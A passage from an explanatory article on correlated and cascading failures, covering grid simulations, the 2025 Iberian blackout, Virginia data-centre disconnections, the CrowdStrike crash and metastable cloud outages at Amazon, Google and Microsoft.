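The researchers also tested all 2,117 pairs of lines whose removal did not itself disconnect the network. They removed each pair in three ways: one line and then the other after the grid had settled, the same two in the opposite order, and both together. They judged each outcome by the number of nodes in the largest connected part of the grid at the end.

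At least one of the three schedules caused a cascade in about 635 of the pairs (30.0%). The order or timing changed the final size in 27.9% of those 635. One of the two sequences did best in 20.8%, both sequences did equally well and better than simultaneous removal in 4.3%, and simultaneous removal did better than both sequences in 2.8%.

Simultaneous removal was the worst choice in at least 4.3% of cases. It may also have been the worst in some of the cases where one sequence beat the other, but the published figures don't show those separately.

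Five standard test systems show a similar pattern. The percentages in the table are shares of the pairs that caused a cascade.

| System | Pairs tried | Pairs with a cascade | Order or timing mattered | Both sequences better than simultaneous | Simultaneous better than both sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iceland | 2,117 | about 635 | 27.9% | 4.3% | 2.8% |
| IEEE 14 | 163 | 45 | 38% | 18% | 0% |
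| IEEE 39 | 562 | 81 | 53% | 14% | 6% |
| IEEE 57 | 2,859 | 220 | 38% | 3% | 3% |
| PEGASE 89 | 17,739 | 1,092 | 28% | 3% | 3% |
| IEEE 118 | 14,289 | 946 | 60% | 8% | 3% |

In most of the systems, timing made no difference to the majority of cascades, and simultaneous losses were clearly better or worse than successive ones only occasionally. But the simulations did not include any readjustment of the grid between the two removals, so the comparison covers only the effects of the swings and of lines lost in the first cascade. It leaves out the benefit that operators gained in the example of four lines.

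A power grid can have several stable states with different numbers of lines in service, and Yang and Motter explain why a disturbed grid may not settle in the one with the fewest failures. They define a quantity, similar to energy, that always falls as the grid moves towards a stable state. The grid can pass the nearest stable state and settle in one where this quantity is lower, much as a rolling ball can pass the nearest hollow and stop in a deeper one. In the smallest test system, the grid did not reach the available state with the fewest failures in 98% of cases after seven successive line removals.

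The simulation probably exaggerates how often a brief swing disconnects a line. It switches off a line almost as soon as the line's load exceeds its capacity, but real lines take time to overheat, as they did in Ohio on the day of the 2003 blackout. Relays can act much faster, and some did later that day, so brief swings can disconnect real lines. How often this happens would depend on the relay settings. The study also used the same damping for every generator and left out pairs of lines whose loss would split the network immediately.

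### When more failures do less damage

Losing two lines at once can do less damage than losing them in turn, because removing a route can keep power away from a weak line. In one of the Icelandic examples, losing a single line overloads a second and cuts off a generator, resulting in a loss of 189 MW. If a third line is disconnected at the same moment as the first, there is no overload and nothing further fails.

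*Power Grid Vulnerability to Geographically Correlated Failures* (2012) contains a simpler example. Ten towns lie in a ring. Each has two districts, east and west, that use 1 unit of power each, and a power station that produces 2 units. Two lines run from the station to each district and carry half a unit apiece. Another line joins each town's east district to the next town's west district and normally carries nothing. Assume every line can carry at most 0.6 units.

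Both lines to the west district of one town fail. The town's station must now send all its power through the east district, putting 1 unit on each of the two lines there. The east district uses 1 unit, and the other goes on to the west district of the next town. That district then draws nothing from its own station, so that station also sends all its power east. This continues round the ring until a unit reaches the district that lost its lines. The eastern lines in every town and the lines between towns now each carry 1 unit, so they trip. Only the west districts of the other nine towns keep their power, so 45% of the original demand is still met.

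If all six lines in and around the first town fail at once, that town loses power, but the other nine are unaffected and the grid still serves 90% of its demand. This does much less damage than the failure of just two of the same six lines, because the other four failures isolate the town before the disturbance can spread. If those four lines failed an hour later, the damage would already have happened.

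Soltan, Mazauric and Zussman (2014), in *Cascading Failures in Power Grids*, proved that in some grids the loss of one line eventually cuts off every customer, while the loss of that line and others together cuts off nobody and leaves the network connected. Losing those lines simultaneously is therefore better, by the largest possible margin, than losing them in a sequence that begins with the line whose loss alone causes the blackout.

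This proves that such grids can exist but doesn't show how common they are. It makes planning harder, because planners can't assume a small set of failures is safe just because a larger set that includes it did no harm. Soltan and colleagues also proved that finding the most damaging set of a given size is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly for every large grid. They showed that a tiny reduction in one line's capacity can turn a harmless failure into a total blackout, so a model with slightly wrong data may give the wrong answer.

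The 2012 study suggests that extra initial failures rarely reduce the total damage when the initial damage is confined to one area. It simulated the destruction of every line within 50 km of a point, for 61,327 points in a model of the western United States with 18,681 lines. In these simulations, larger initial failures seldom did less damage than smaller ones inside them, and the difference was marginal when they did.

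Their simulations also suggest that simultaneous failures can leave operators less time to intervene, a difference that the final damage doesn't show. A cascade that starts with a few failures usually spreads slowly at first, but many of the clustered failures spread quickly from the start. In the first round after a failure near San Francisco, the worst-affected line carried 902 times its capacity. After one on the border of Idaho, Montana and Wyoming, the worst-affected line carried 6.7 times its capacity, and few lines had failed after five rounds. The outcomes were similar if nobody acted, with 30% and 39% of demand still served, but only the slower cascade would have left much time to act.

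These results come from a simplified power-flow model whose rounds have no fixed length in minutes. Most of the lines had 20% spare capacity, which the researchers considered pessimistic. When capacity was twice the normal flow, the failure on the Idaho border caused almost no loss.

### Together, apart or in clusters

The cases can be compared using D(n), the damage that n similar failures do when they happen together. If the failures happen separately and the system recovers fully after each one, the total damage is n × D(1). Simultaneous failures therefore do more damage than separate ones if D(n) is greater than n × D(1), the same damage if the two are equal, and less if D(n) is smaller.

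Suppose two parts of a waterworks fail and each takes four hours to repair. If the parts are two pumps serving one village, and either is enough on its own, separate failures do no harm but simultaneous ones leave the village without water for four hours. If each pump serves its own village, each village loses four hours of water whatever the timing. If the parts are a single pump and the single pipe it feeds, the village is without water for eight hours when they fail on different days, but only four when they fail together.

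Simultaneous failures are worse than staggered ones when the components back each other up, share a load that operators could have reduced in time, or need the same repair crews. They are also worse when a burst of failures can push a network into a state that ordinary repairs can't reverse. Timing makes no difference when the components have nothing in common. Simultaneous failures are better than staggered ones when they affect the same customers, or when one loss removes the route by which another would have caused an overload.

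The effect of simultaneous failures can depend on how many there are. Losing one of the four lines into the city does no harm. Losing two at once causes a blackout, but losing three or four at once cuts off no more load than losing two. Four failures in a year cause no blackout if crews repair each line before the next fails, one blackout if all four lines fail together, and two if they fail in pairs six months apart. Clusters just large enough to bring a system down can therefore do more damage than the same failures all at once, unless the larger event takes much longer to repair.

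## Equipment that disconnects or switches at the same moment

A relay or backup system protects the equipment behind it. One solar plant disconnecting because of high voltage hardly affects the rest of the grid. But if hundreds of plants have similar settings, the same rise in voltage can disconnect many of them within seconds, even though each relay works as its owner intended. Under the N-1 rule, a group of plants disconnected by one fault counts as a single loss, but planners can prepare for that loss only if they know the group exists.

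### High voltage in Spain

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed, and more than 50 million people lost power. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing by the official investigators, describes it as the first blackout on the European grid to result from overvoltage. The 2003 blackouts in Ohio and Italy resulted from overloaded lines and too little generation.

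Reactive power helps explain how high voltage can spread, and Bialek (2026) describes it for non-specialists in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout*. In an alternating-current grid, some energy flows back and forth between the source and the coils and capacitors connected to it, and reactive power measures this flow. It does no useful work, but it affects the voltage. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage nearby, and equipment that produces it raises the voltage. A power line does both, and a lightly loaded line can produce more than it absorbs. Reactive power doesn't travel well over long distances, so operators have to balance it locally.

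Conventional power stations can adjust how much reactive power they absorb as the voltage changes. Solar and wind plants can do this too, and in Portugal they did. In Spain the rules required them to absorb it in fixed proportion to the power they generated, whatever the voltage, so when a plant reduced its output, it also absorbed less reactive power and the voltage rose.

In the half hour before the blackout, voltage and power in Spain oscillated twice, for a few minutes each time. Operators calmed the oscillations by reconnecting lines and reducing exports to France. Both measures reduced the load on the lines, which raised the voltage. Because the voltage dipped during the oscillations, operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors, which are large coils that absorb reactive power. Staff switched these reactors by hand, and at 12:32 only about 58% of the country's reactor capacity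 was in use.

### Seventy-eight seconds

| Time | Change | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00–12:32:48 | about 500 MW | Large renewable plants reduced their output |
| 12:32:00–12:32:57 | 208 MW | Smaller wind and solar units cut output or disconnected |
| 12:32:00–12:32:57 | about 317 MW | Local networks drew more power from the main grid |
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW | A transformer near Granada disconnected, and several plants with it |
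| 12:33:16 | 727 MW | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnected |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | 928 MW | Wind and solar plants disconnected in five provinces |

The trade magazine POWER reports a total loss of more than 2,500 MW in about 78 seconds. The three large disconnections add up to 2,010 MW, so the total must include other changes, such as reduced output from plants that stayed connected.

Those reductions mattered because the plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output. *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) estimates that when the large plants cut their output by 500 MW, they also absorbed about 100 megavars less reactive power. (The megavar is the unit of reactive power that corresponds to the megawatt.) The plants that disconnected near Granada had been absorbing another 165 megavars. Without that absorption, the voltage rose further and more plants disconnected,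 so their absorption was lost too.

Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step with the rest of Europe at 12:33:19. Automatic load shedding followed, as designed, but it was meant for a shortage of generation. Here it disconnected customers whose equipment was absorbing reactive power and left the lines even more lightly loaded, so the voltage rose again. Bialek adds that the blackout would have happened even without the load shedding. By 12:33:24 the peninsula had lost its last link to France.

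### Which part was shared, and which was cascade

Many of the Spanish plants ran under the fixed-proportion rule, so they could not respond to the rising voltage. The panel also found that many protection settings broke the applicable requirements or did not suit the grid's needs. Some relays were set to trip below the voltage at which plants were allowed to disconnect, and some tripped instantly, without a delay in which the voltage could have fallen again.

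The upper limit on Spain's 400 kV grid was 435 kV, compared with 420 kV in Portugal. When the Granada transformer disconnected, the 400 kV grid there was at 417.9 kV. Relays often measure voltage inside a plant's own network or on the lower side of a transformer, and the voltage there can be too high while the main grid is still within its limits. Operators who watch only the main grid can therefore miss the danger.

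In the cascade, each disconnection pushed other plants past their voltage limits, so they disconnected too. This can happen even when plants have different settings, as long as they are operating close enough to their limits. The feedback and the low settings reinforced each other, because the first rise in voltage could disconnect more plants when their limits were set too low.

The share of the 2,010 MW due to each cause is unknown. The panel could not establish why most of the plants in the last group tripped. According to its final report, quoted in WattClarity's *Final Report released 'Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal'* (2026), the owners of these plants said they had no fault records. Some clocks were also too inaccurate to show the exact order of events. The second large disconnection came 19 seconds after the first, and the third came within about a second of the second. This timing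 is consistent with an accelerating cascade, but it does not prove that each group tripped because of the one before, since the voltage was also rising for other reasons, such as rooftop solar panels disconnecting.

### The grid operator and the generators

Red Eléctrica (2025), the company that runs Spain's main grid, asked in its own report for a review of overvoltage settings to prevent "incorrect disconnections". It also wanted all generators to be required to provide automatic voltage control. In its view, then, plants disconnected when they should have stayed connected and did too little to hold the voltage down.

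EPRI, an American research institute, presents the generating companies' side in a review sponsored by Iberdrola and Endesa. It says that Spain's grid had repeatedly exceeded its voltage limits and that overvoltage had often disconnected plants and customers. It treats these disconnections as symptoms of a wider failure to control voltage, and notes that the grid had little equipment of its own that could respond quickly.

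The panel's evidence supports part of each position. Some plants did disconnect too early, and some conventional power stations absorbed less reactive power than the rules required. But the shunt reactors had to be switched manually, and pv magazine reports that Red Eléctrica's operators could not see in real time how far the generators were falling short. The regulators also contributed. The UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) notes that Red Eléctrica had asked for stricter rules on renewable plants and was waiting for approval.

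The panel declined to assign liability. Its 49 members came from grid operators, regional coordination centres and regulators, including Red Eléctrica and the Spanish regulator, CNMC. None came from the generating companies. Two experts from unaffected grid operators led the panel. In April 2026 CNMC opened proceedings against Red Eléctrica and the large generating companies, and the proceedings had not concluded by August.

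Spain began authorising renewable plants to control voltage in October 2025. This counters the feedback directly, because a plant that absorbs more reactive power as the voltage rises brings the voltage back down.

### Three dips in a minute

On the evening of 10 July 2024, equipment at data centres in Virginia disconnected from the grid, cutting demand by about 1,500 MW, according to NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* (January 2025).

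The event began when a lightning arrester failed and caused a short circuit on a 230 kV line. Relays disconnect a line after a short circuit, then automatically reconnect it in case the cause has gone, such as a branch that has fallen clear. Here the relays tried to reconnect the line three times from each end. The fault was permanent, so the attempts caused more short circuits, and the voltage in the area dipped six times in 82 seconds. Each dip lasted less than a tenth of a second and lowered the voltage to between 25% and 40% of normal.

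Data centres switch to batteries during a voltage dip and usually return to grid power a moment later. But many also count the dips, and if there are too many in a short time, typically three in one minute, they move to backup power and stay there until somebody reconnects them by hand. This is a sensible precaution for a single data centre, because repeated dips suggest that the supply is unreliable, and the batteries can only carry the load for a short time.

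| Dip | Seconds after the first |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 15.9 |
| 4 | 21.3 |
| 5 | 76.2 |
| 6 | 81.7 |

The third dip came well within the minute, and about 1,260 MW of demand disconnected at that moment and stayed off for hours. NERC attributes most of the loss to how the reconnection attempts interacted with the counters.

If the same six dips had been at least 31 seconds apart, a counter with this typical setting would never have reached three, because no three dips would have fallen within a minute. At 31-second intervals, the whole sequence would have taken just over two and a half minutes. The last three dips spanned 60.4 seconds, which was slightly too long for them to bring the counter to three by themselves.

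Some data centres, however, use a heavy flywheel and a diesel engine instead of batteries. These systems disconnect from the grid after a single dip rather than counting several, and somebody usually has to switch them back. They may account for some of the roughly 240 MW that did not disconnect at the third dip, though NERC gives no breakdown. Spacing out the dips would therefore have prevented most of the loss, but perhaps not all of it.

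The grid now had more generation than it needed. Its frequency rose slightly, to 60.047 hertz, and its voltage reached 7% above normal before operators lowered it by disconnecting capacitors. Neither rise was dangerous, but NERC was concerned that operators had not expected the loss of load and that the next one could be larger.

This was a common-cause failure rather than a cascade. One faulty line caused the same voltage dips at every data centre in the area, and similar counters responded in the same way. NERC's review gives no indication that one data centre's disconnection caused another's.

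Repeated reconnection also caused problems in the Australian state of Victoria on 13 February 2024, after several transmission towers had collapsed. WattClarity's *Final incident report on the power system incident of 13th February 2024* reports that the resulting voltage dips made the conveyors that feed coal to the Loy Yang A power station restart. The station's four generating units shared this weakness and all disconnected, accounting for 2,210 of the 2,507 MW of generation lost in the state.

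### A larger loss, and a second wave

Virginia had another sudden loss of about 1,500 MW of demand on 17 February 2025, and a much larger one on 22 July 2026. PJM, the region's grid operator, says a mechanical failure took a 230 kV line out of service at 7:56 that morning. The protection cleared the fault correctly, but data centres using 2,970 MW switched to backup power. The voltage then rose, which caused a second group, using 1,099 MW, to disconnect. Demand across PJM's whole area fell by a net 3,779 MW, somewhat less than the two groups' combined demand. PJM and the local utility, Dominion, have released only preliminary findings, which don't explain the difference.

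The second group makes this event more worrying than the one in 2024. If the preliminary account is right, the first disconnections caused the second, as in Spain. Power plants there had disconnected and stopped absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage. In Virginia, the voltage rose because the grid lost demand. PJM rebalanced supply and demand within nine minutes and reported no significant effect on reliability.

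A PJM manager, Emanuel Bernabeu, said the data centres were disconnecting too early. He compared them to solar and wind plants, whose settings had once made them disconnect during minor disturbances. The data centres' owners have little reason to object to disconnecting early, since their computers keep running. POWER similarly says that trouble on the grid doesn't appear as a problem in a data centre's own log.

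In its 2025 review, NERC advised utilities to find out how large customers respond to faults, study how much demand could disappear at once, and consider this when programming lines to reconnect. In a presentation that March, NERC (2025) called the counting arrangement "3 strikes you're out" and planned to examine whether its standards needed to change. NERC (2026) then reviewed cryptocurrency mines that cut their demand during voltage dips.

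None of this bound the data centres, which were not subject to NERC's reliability standards. On 16 July 2026, six days before the largest event, FERC ordered NERC to write enforceable standards and submit the first set by the end of the year. According to PJM, that first set will not include requirements for which dips a data centre must withstand without disconnecting. NERC is expected to add those in 2027.

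### Household devices

Household devices far outnumber data centres, and many of these devices, such as water heaters and air conditioners, now connect to the internet. Researchers disagree about whether switching very many of them on or off together could cause a blackout. Soltan, Mittal and Poor (2018) concluded from simulations that it could. Huang and colleagues (2019) simulated a large North American grid and its protective equipment. They found that such switching could split the grid into parts or lead to load shedding, but that existing protection limited the effect and could usually prevent a complete blackout.

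The result therefore depends heavily on whether the model includes protection, and a model that does is closer to a real grid. Huang and colleagues' finding is reassuring about sudden power shortages, which automatic load shedding is designed to correct. It is less reassuring about high voltage, because load shedding in Spain worked correctly but could not stop the collapse. Both studies are simulations, and neither shows that household devices have caused a blackout.

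Simultaneous switching also complicates ordinary planning. Suppose 1,000 households each have a 3 kW water heater that runs for an hour a night, and a cheap tariff begins at midnight. If every timer switches on at midnight, the heaters' combined demand jumps to 3,000 kW, stays there for an hour and drops to zero. If the heaters start at random times over seven hours, about 143 are on at a typical moment, using about 430 kW. The total energy is the same, but the local network needs only about a seventh of the capacity to supply them.

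A shorter delay slows the rise in demand but doesn't lower the peak. If the heaters start at random over ten minutes, demand climbs by about 300 kW a minute instead of jumping, which gives power stations time to follow, but all 1,000 heaters are still on together by ten past midnight. To lower the peak as well, the starts have to be spread over more time than each heater runs. The same would apply to an AI system that scheduled demand for many homes.

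### Staggered settings and random delays

Owners can also give different devices different settings. Suppose the owners of the 1,260 MW in Virginia had set a third of their counters to disconnect after three dips in a minute, a third after four and a third after five. The first third, 420 MW, would have disconnected at the third dip, and the second third at the fourth dip, about five seconds later. The last third would have stayed connected, because the fifth dip came more than a minute after the first. The largest single loss would have been 420 MW instead of 1,260 MW, provided the data centres could safely ride through the extra dips.

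Staggering the settings is harder when each disconnection makes the next more likely. For example, ten solar plants might each raise the voltage by 1 kV when they disconnect. If all ten are set to disconnect at 436 kV, they disconnect together in a common-cause failure. If their settings are half a kilovolt apart, starting at 436 kV, the first disconnection raises the voltage to 437 kV. That disconnects the next two plants, and the cascade soon disconnects the rest.

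If the plants' disconnection limits are set 2 kV apart, the voltage is 437 kV after the first plant disconnects. The next plant's limit is 438 kV, so the cascade stops unless something else raises the voltage. The gaps between limits have to be larger than the voltage rise that each disconnection causes. But with 2 kV gaps, the tenth plant would have to stay connected up to 454 kV, which its equipment might not withstand.

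Delays avoid this difficulty by giving something else time to lower the voltage before a relay acts. Albustami, Almassalkhi and Taha (2026), in *The Race between Protection and Control*, tested how long the delay would have to be. They simulated four grids, one of which reproduces the mechanism of the Spanish cascade. The relays disconnect a plant if the voltage stays more than 10% above normal for a set time. They tested 549 combinations of a relay and an event that would push the voltage at that relay over the limit.

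When the relays waited no longer than 20 milliseconds, even the fastest controls were too slow to keep every plant connected. With a 160-millisecond delay, the available controls could prevent the trip in all 549 cases. With a one-second delay, the controls were not needed in 255 cases because the voltage fell on its own. A North American standard already requires solar and wind plants to stay connected for one second at this voltage, but the requirement applies to the voltage on the grid side of the plant's transformer, and the relay may be elsewhere.

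The simulations covered only the two seconds after each event, in grids the researchers had deliberately put close to their limits. The results also depend on when a relay resets. If its timer keeps running until the voltage has fallen 2% below the limit, the controls may have to do much more. A delay helps only if the voltage comes down before the delay ends, so with a one-second delay, the other 294 cases would still have needed the controls.

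Random delays work best when devices reconnect. A data centre on backup power doesn't have to return to the grid the moment the voltage is normal, and if sites return a few minutes apart, demand rises gradually instead of jumping. NERC's review recommends agreeing in advance how quickly large customers may reconnect. A plant facing a damaging voltage can't wait a random number of minutes to disconnect, because any delay has to stay within what its equipment can withstand.

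## Shared software faults and overload on restart

The data centres that disconnected together in Virginia were all close to the same faulty power line, but computers that share software can fail together wherever they are. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, an American security company, sent its customers an update that crashed millions of Windows computers around the world.

CrowdStrike's Falcon program monitors computers for signs of attack, and the company regularly sends it small files that describe new kinds of attack. The Hacker News' *CrowdStrike Reveals Root Cause* (2024) traces the crash mainly to a mismatch in one such file, which required 21 inputs when Falcon supplied fewer. Falcon tried to read the missing input and read memory beyond the end of its data. CrowdStrike's *Tech Analysis* says this happened in the kernel, the core of Windows, where such an error stops the whole computer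 rather than just one program.

Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the outage affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows computers. The damage was widespread because many of CrowdStrike's customers run critical services. According to UPI's *Mass outage affecting Windows hosts causes global travel chaos* (2024), three large American airlines grounded their flights, the outage affected 15 British train companies, and Sky TV went off the air for several hours. Hospitals, banks and stock exchanges also had trouble. Many emergency call centres in Alaska stopped working properly, and staff at Delhi airport wrote flight information on whiteboards.

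This was a common-cause failure, because no computer's crash caused another computer to crash. CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* adds that computers running Linux or macOS didn't use the file and weren't affected.

CrowdStrike replaced the file within hours, which protected computers that hadn't yet loaded it. A computer that had already crashed would often restart, load the same file and crash again before it could download the new one. The remedy, according to GeekWire's *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices*, was to start the machine in safe mode, which loads only the essential parts of Windows, and delete the file. Technicians had to do this by hand on each computer unless their organisation could automate it, so a few people could have thousands of machines to repair in one company.

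CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that over 97% of the usual number of Windows machines running Falcon were online by 24 July, and about 99% by 29 July. That number normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so 99% is close to a full recovery. Both percentages include computers that never crashed, so they don't show how many of the 8.5 million that crashed were still down.

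### Why the grids kept running

The update stopped office computers and servers but did not cause any electricity grid to collapse, probably because the devices that keep power flowing, such as protection relays and generator controls, mostly don't run ordinary Windows. Power lines also keep carrying electricity when operators can't monitor them, as in Ohio in 2003. This explanation is based on how grids are built, not on a survey of utilities that day.

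If all the computers in a control room crashed, that would still be dangerous, as the failed alarms were in Ohio, but a blackout would follow only if power lines also failed within the same few hours.

### An overload that outlasts its cause

Some computer services stay down after engineers have fixed the original fault. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) calls this a metastable failure. A trigger, such as a brief outage, overloads the service, and the overload continues after the trigger has gone. This often happens because programs resend unanswered requests, which adds to the load. *Modeling Metastability* (Haeberlen, 2025) points out that in an ordinary overload, the service recovers once the shock has passed.

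Suppose a service can handle 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 700, each from a different user. If a user's program gets no answer within two seconds, it tries again, up to three attempts in all. The service handles requests in the order they arrive and can't detect which programs have stopped waiting.

The service stops for ten seconds, and requests queue. At first 700 arrive each second. Second attempts begin after two seconds and raise the rate to 1,400, and third attempts begin after four seconds and raise it to 2,100. When the service restarts, 16,800 requests are waiting, which is nearly 17 seconds of work.

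The service starts with the oldest requests, whose senders gave up long ago. By the time it reaches the newer ones, their senders have given up too. Because every attempt fails, every sender makes all three attempts, and 2,100 requests a second keep arriving. The queue grows by 1,100 requests a second even though the service is working at full capacity.

After the outage, the service remains overloaded even though it has no more users than the day before, when it had capacity to spare. With three attempts per user, the queue would shrink by itself only if fewer than 333 new users arrived each second, keeping the total below the service's capacity of 1,000 attempts a second. If the programs had waited without retrying, the outage would have left a queue of 7,000 requests, which the spare capacity of 300 a second would have cleared in about 23 seconds.

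Engineers can break the loop by emptying the queue, admitting at most 900 requests a second and rejecting the rest immediately. Programs whose requests are admitted get an answer in time and stop retrying. The service can now satisfy 900 users a second and only 700 new ones arrive, so the retries die out. As in the networks studied by Majdandzic and colleagues, the service can be either healthy or failed at the same level of demand.

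The examples that Bronson and colleagues gave were simplified versions of failures at Facebook. In *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, Huang, Magnusson and colleagues searched public incident reports from organisations of many sizes to find out how common the problem was elsewhere. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines queueing theory with simulations to predict when a service is vulnerable. Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon, welcomed the 2021 paper by Bronson and colleagues but thought it overstated its novelty, because people in control engineering, health care and operations research already knew about such problems (Brooker, 2021).

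### Amazon, October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computers and databases to other companies. In October 2025 its services in Northern Virginia failed, and thousands of sites and apps, including Signal and Snapchat, crashed or slowed. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes the sequence of failures.

| Pacific time, 19–20 October | Event |
|---|---|
| 23:48 | The addresses of a database called DynamoDB disappear |
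| 02:25 | Engineers restore the addresses |
| 04:14 | Engineers limit incoming work and begin restarting management computers |
| 05:28 | The management system is working again, but network settings are backing up |
| 09:36 | Engineers switch off the automatic removal of faulty equipment |
| 10:36 | Network settings reach new machines at normal speed |
| 14:20 | The outage ends |

The first fault was in the software that keeps DynamoDB's addresses up to date in DNS, the directory that computers use to find one another. One copy of this software was running unusually late and overwrote a newer set of addresses with an old one. Another copy then deleted the old set in a routine clean-up, which left no addresses.

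AWS has a management system that holds a lease on each of its physical servers and checks the server every few minutes. The checks depended on DynamoDB, so the leases gradually expired during the first fault. Customers' existing virtual machines kept running, but AWS could not start new ones on a server without a lease.

When the database came back, the system tried to renew the expired leases. It had so many to renew that the attempts timed out before it could finish them, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse". The system recovered only after engineers limited new work and restarted some of its computers to empty their queues.

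This fits the definition of a metastable failure well. The trigger was gone by 02:25, but the overload lasted another three hours because timeouts created the extra work that sustained it. AWS doesn't publish the rates at which work arrived and left, so we can't check the arithmetic as we did in the example. We also don't know whether the queue would eventually have cleared without help.

Part of the later trouble was ordinary overload, as AWS worked through network settings that had piled up while the leases were missing. But AWS was also putting new machines into service before their settings arrived, so automatic health checks kept failing on working equipment. The system removed this equipment, returned it when the next check passed, and then removed it again. This switching overloaded the health checks, which led to more removals. The first fault lasted 2 hours and 37 minutes, or 18%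 of the outage.

### Google, June 2025

Google's outage on 12 June 2025 also had two parts. *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a notice from Google's customer Ventrata, reprints Google's report on the outage. The failure was in Service Control, a program that checks whether each request to Google's cloud is authorised and within the customer's quota.

Two weeks earlier, Google had added new code to Service Control, one region at a time. The faulty part of the code ran only after a certain kind of policy change, and nobody made one during the rollout. On 12 June somebody entered a policy with blank fields. Google's systems copied it around the world within seconds, and Service Control crashed in every region, restarted and crashed again. Engineers found the cause within ten minutes and switched off the faulty code everywhere within 40 minutes.

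The smaller regions then recovered. In the largest regions, so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded the database they all read from. The program lacked randomised exponential backoff, in which each copy waits a random time before retrying, and longer after each failure. Engineers slowed the restarts and sent some traffic to other databases.

Recovery in the worst-affected region took up to about 2 hours and 40 minutes. ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* counts this on top of the first 40 minutes, though Google's wording could also mean the total. Either way, the overload there lasted longer than the original fault. Google's outage is weaker evidence of a metastable failure than Amazon's, because Google's report describes a burst of restarts but no loop that would have kept the load high afterwards.

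Google's public status page depended on the same cloud, so the company posted its first notice about an hour late. Some customers' monitoring had also failed, so they could not see what was happening to their own systems.

### Microsoft, November 2026

The largest outage of 2026, as of 20 November, began on 12 November, when Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organisations, went down for 23 hours and 50 minutes. IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reports problems in more than 70 countries, cancelled operations in British hospitals and an estimated loss of $7 billion. The outage lasted longer than Amazon's or Google's. It is harder to compare with CrowdStrike's, because that one disabled whole computers, while this one mainly cut people off from their email.

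IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors* describes a defect in Microsoft's gateway servers, which receive requests from users. An update that began in July introduced the defect, which caused no visible harm for more than three months. Then Teams, Microsoft's meeting service, moved its traffic onto the same gateway while nearly 14% of the servers were offline for an unrelated reason. At the busiest time of the American day, the extra load triggered the defect and servers began to freeze.

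Microsoft's systems redirected traffic from the frozen servers to those still running. If the remaining servers share the load equally, losing 14% of the servers increases the load on each of the rest by about 16%, and losing 80% multiplies it by five. More than 80% froze in under two hours. All the servers shared the defect, and each failure pushed the remaining servers closer to triggering it, so the outage was both a common-cause failure and a cascade. Barriers that should have confined the outage to one group of servers also failed.

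Servers that came back online were flooded with waiting traffic and froze again. This resembles a metastable failure, but the defect was still in the software, so part of the trigger remained. According to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026), engineers had to take the servers out of service in groups, restart them, apply a patch, restart them again and put them back.

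A smaller outage on 20 October shows how a backup can share a fault with the equipment it backs up. A Google data centre in London was running on one of its two power feeds during repairs when that feed failed. The controllers that should have started the generators detected voltage on the disconnected feed and did not start them. Google Cloud (2026) reports that the main and standby controllers ran identical logic, so both failed in the same way, and the batteries ran out within minutes. Work then shifted to Google's other London facilities, which ran short of capacity. Engineers let traffic back in gradually after the power returned.

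CityNews' *The Outage Flu of 2026* (2026) lists these two outages alongside a nationwide halt to American flights and a failure at JPMorgan Chase, all within four weeks. The reported causes were a software defect, an electrical fault, a router replacement and a hardware bug. The timing alone doesn't show that one outage caused another.

### Cold houses

Electricity grids have their own form of overload on restart, called cold load pickup. Thermostats switch heaters and refrigerators on and off, so normally only some are running at any moment. After a long power cut in winter, every house is cold, so when the power returns all the heaters switch on together and stay on until the rooms are warm.

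Suppose a line supplies 1,000 homes, each with 6 kW of electric heating. On a normal winter day each heater is on a third of the time, so together they use about 2,000 kW. A relay disconnects the line if the load goes much above 3,000 kW. After a long outage all the heaters switch on at once and draw 6,000 kW, so the relay trips. The extra demand would fade if the heaters could run for a while, but the relay trips before the houses warm up, so the next attempt to restore power fails in the same way.

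Engineers therefore reconnect customers in steps. Here they could restore 250 homes at a time and wait an hour for each group to warm up.

| Hour | Newly reconnected homes | Homes already warm | Total load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,500 kW | 0 | 1,500 kW |
| 2 | 1,500 kW | 500 kW | 2,000 kW |
| 3 | 1,500 kW | 1,000 kW | 2,500 kW |
| 4 | 1,500 kW | 1,500 kW | 3,000 kW |
| 5 | 0 | 2,000 kW | 2,000 kW |

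The last group waits three hours longer than the first, so its houses are colder and may take more than an hour to warm up.

After a regional blackout, operators also have to restart the power stations, many of which need electricity for their pumps and fans. In a black start, they begin with a few stations that can start without outside power, often hydroelectric plants, and use these to power up the others. Each block of customers they reconnect briefly slows the generators, so the blocks have to be small compared with the generation already running. But operators can't leave the lines almost empty, because a lightly loaded line raises the voltage, as it did in Spain.

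*metastable failures blog post*, a set of personal notes by peixian, lists black starts among metastable failures. As in other metastable failures, a blacked-out grid stays down after the original fault has gone. But it stays down because power stations need power to start, not because of an overload, so it falls outside the narrower definition.

### Staged updates, random delays and load limits

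A company can limit the damage from a faulty update by sending it to a few machines first. If CrowdStrike's file had gone to only 1% of the computers it crashed, about 85,000 would have failed, and the company could have stopped the release. Computers crashed soon after loading the file, so even a short pause before the wider release would have helped. However, releasing updates in stages means that most machines receive information about new attacks later.

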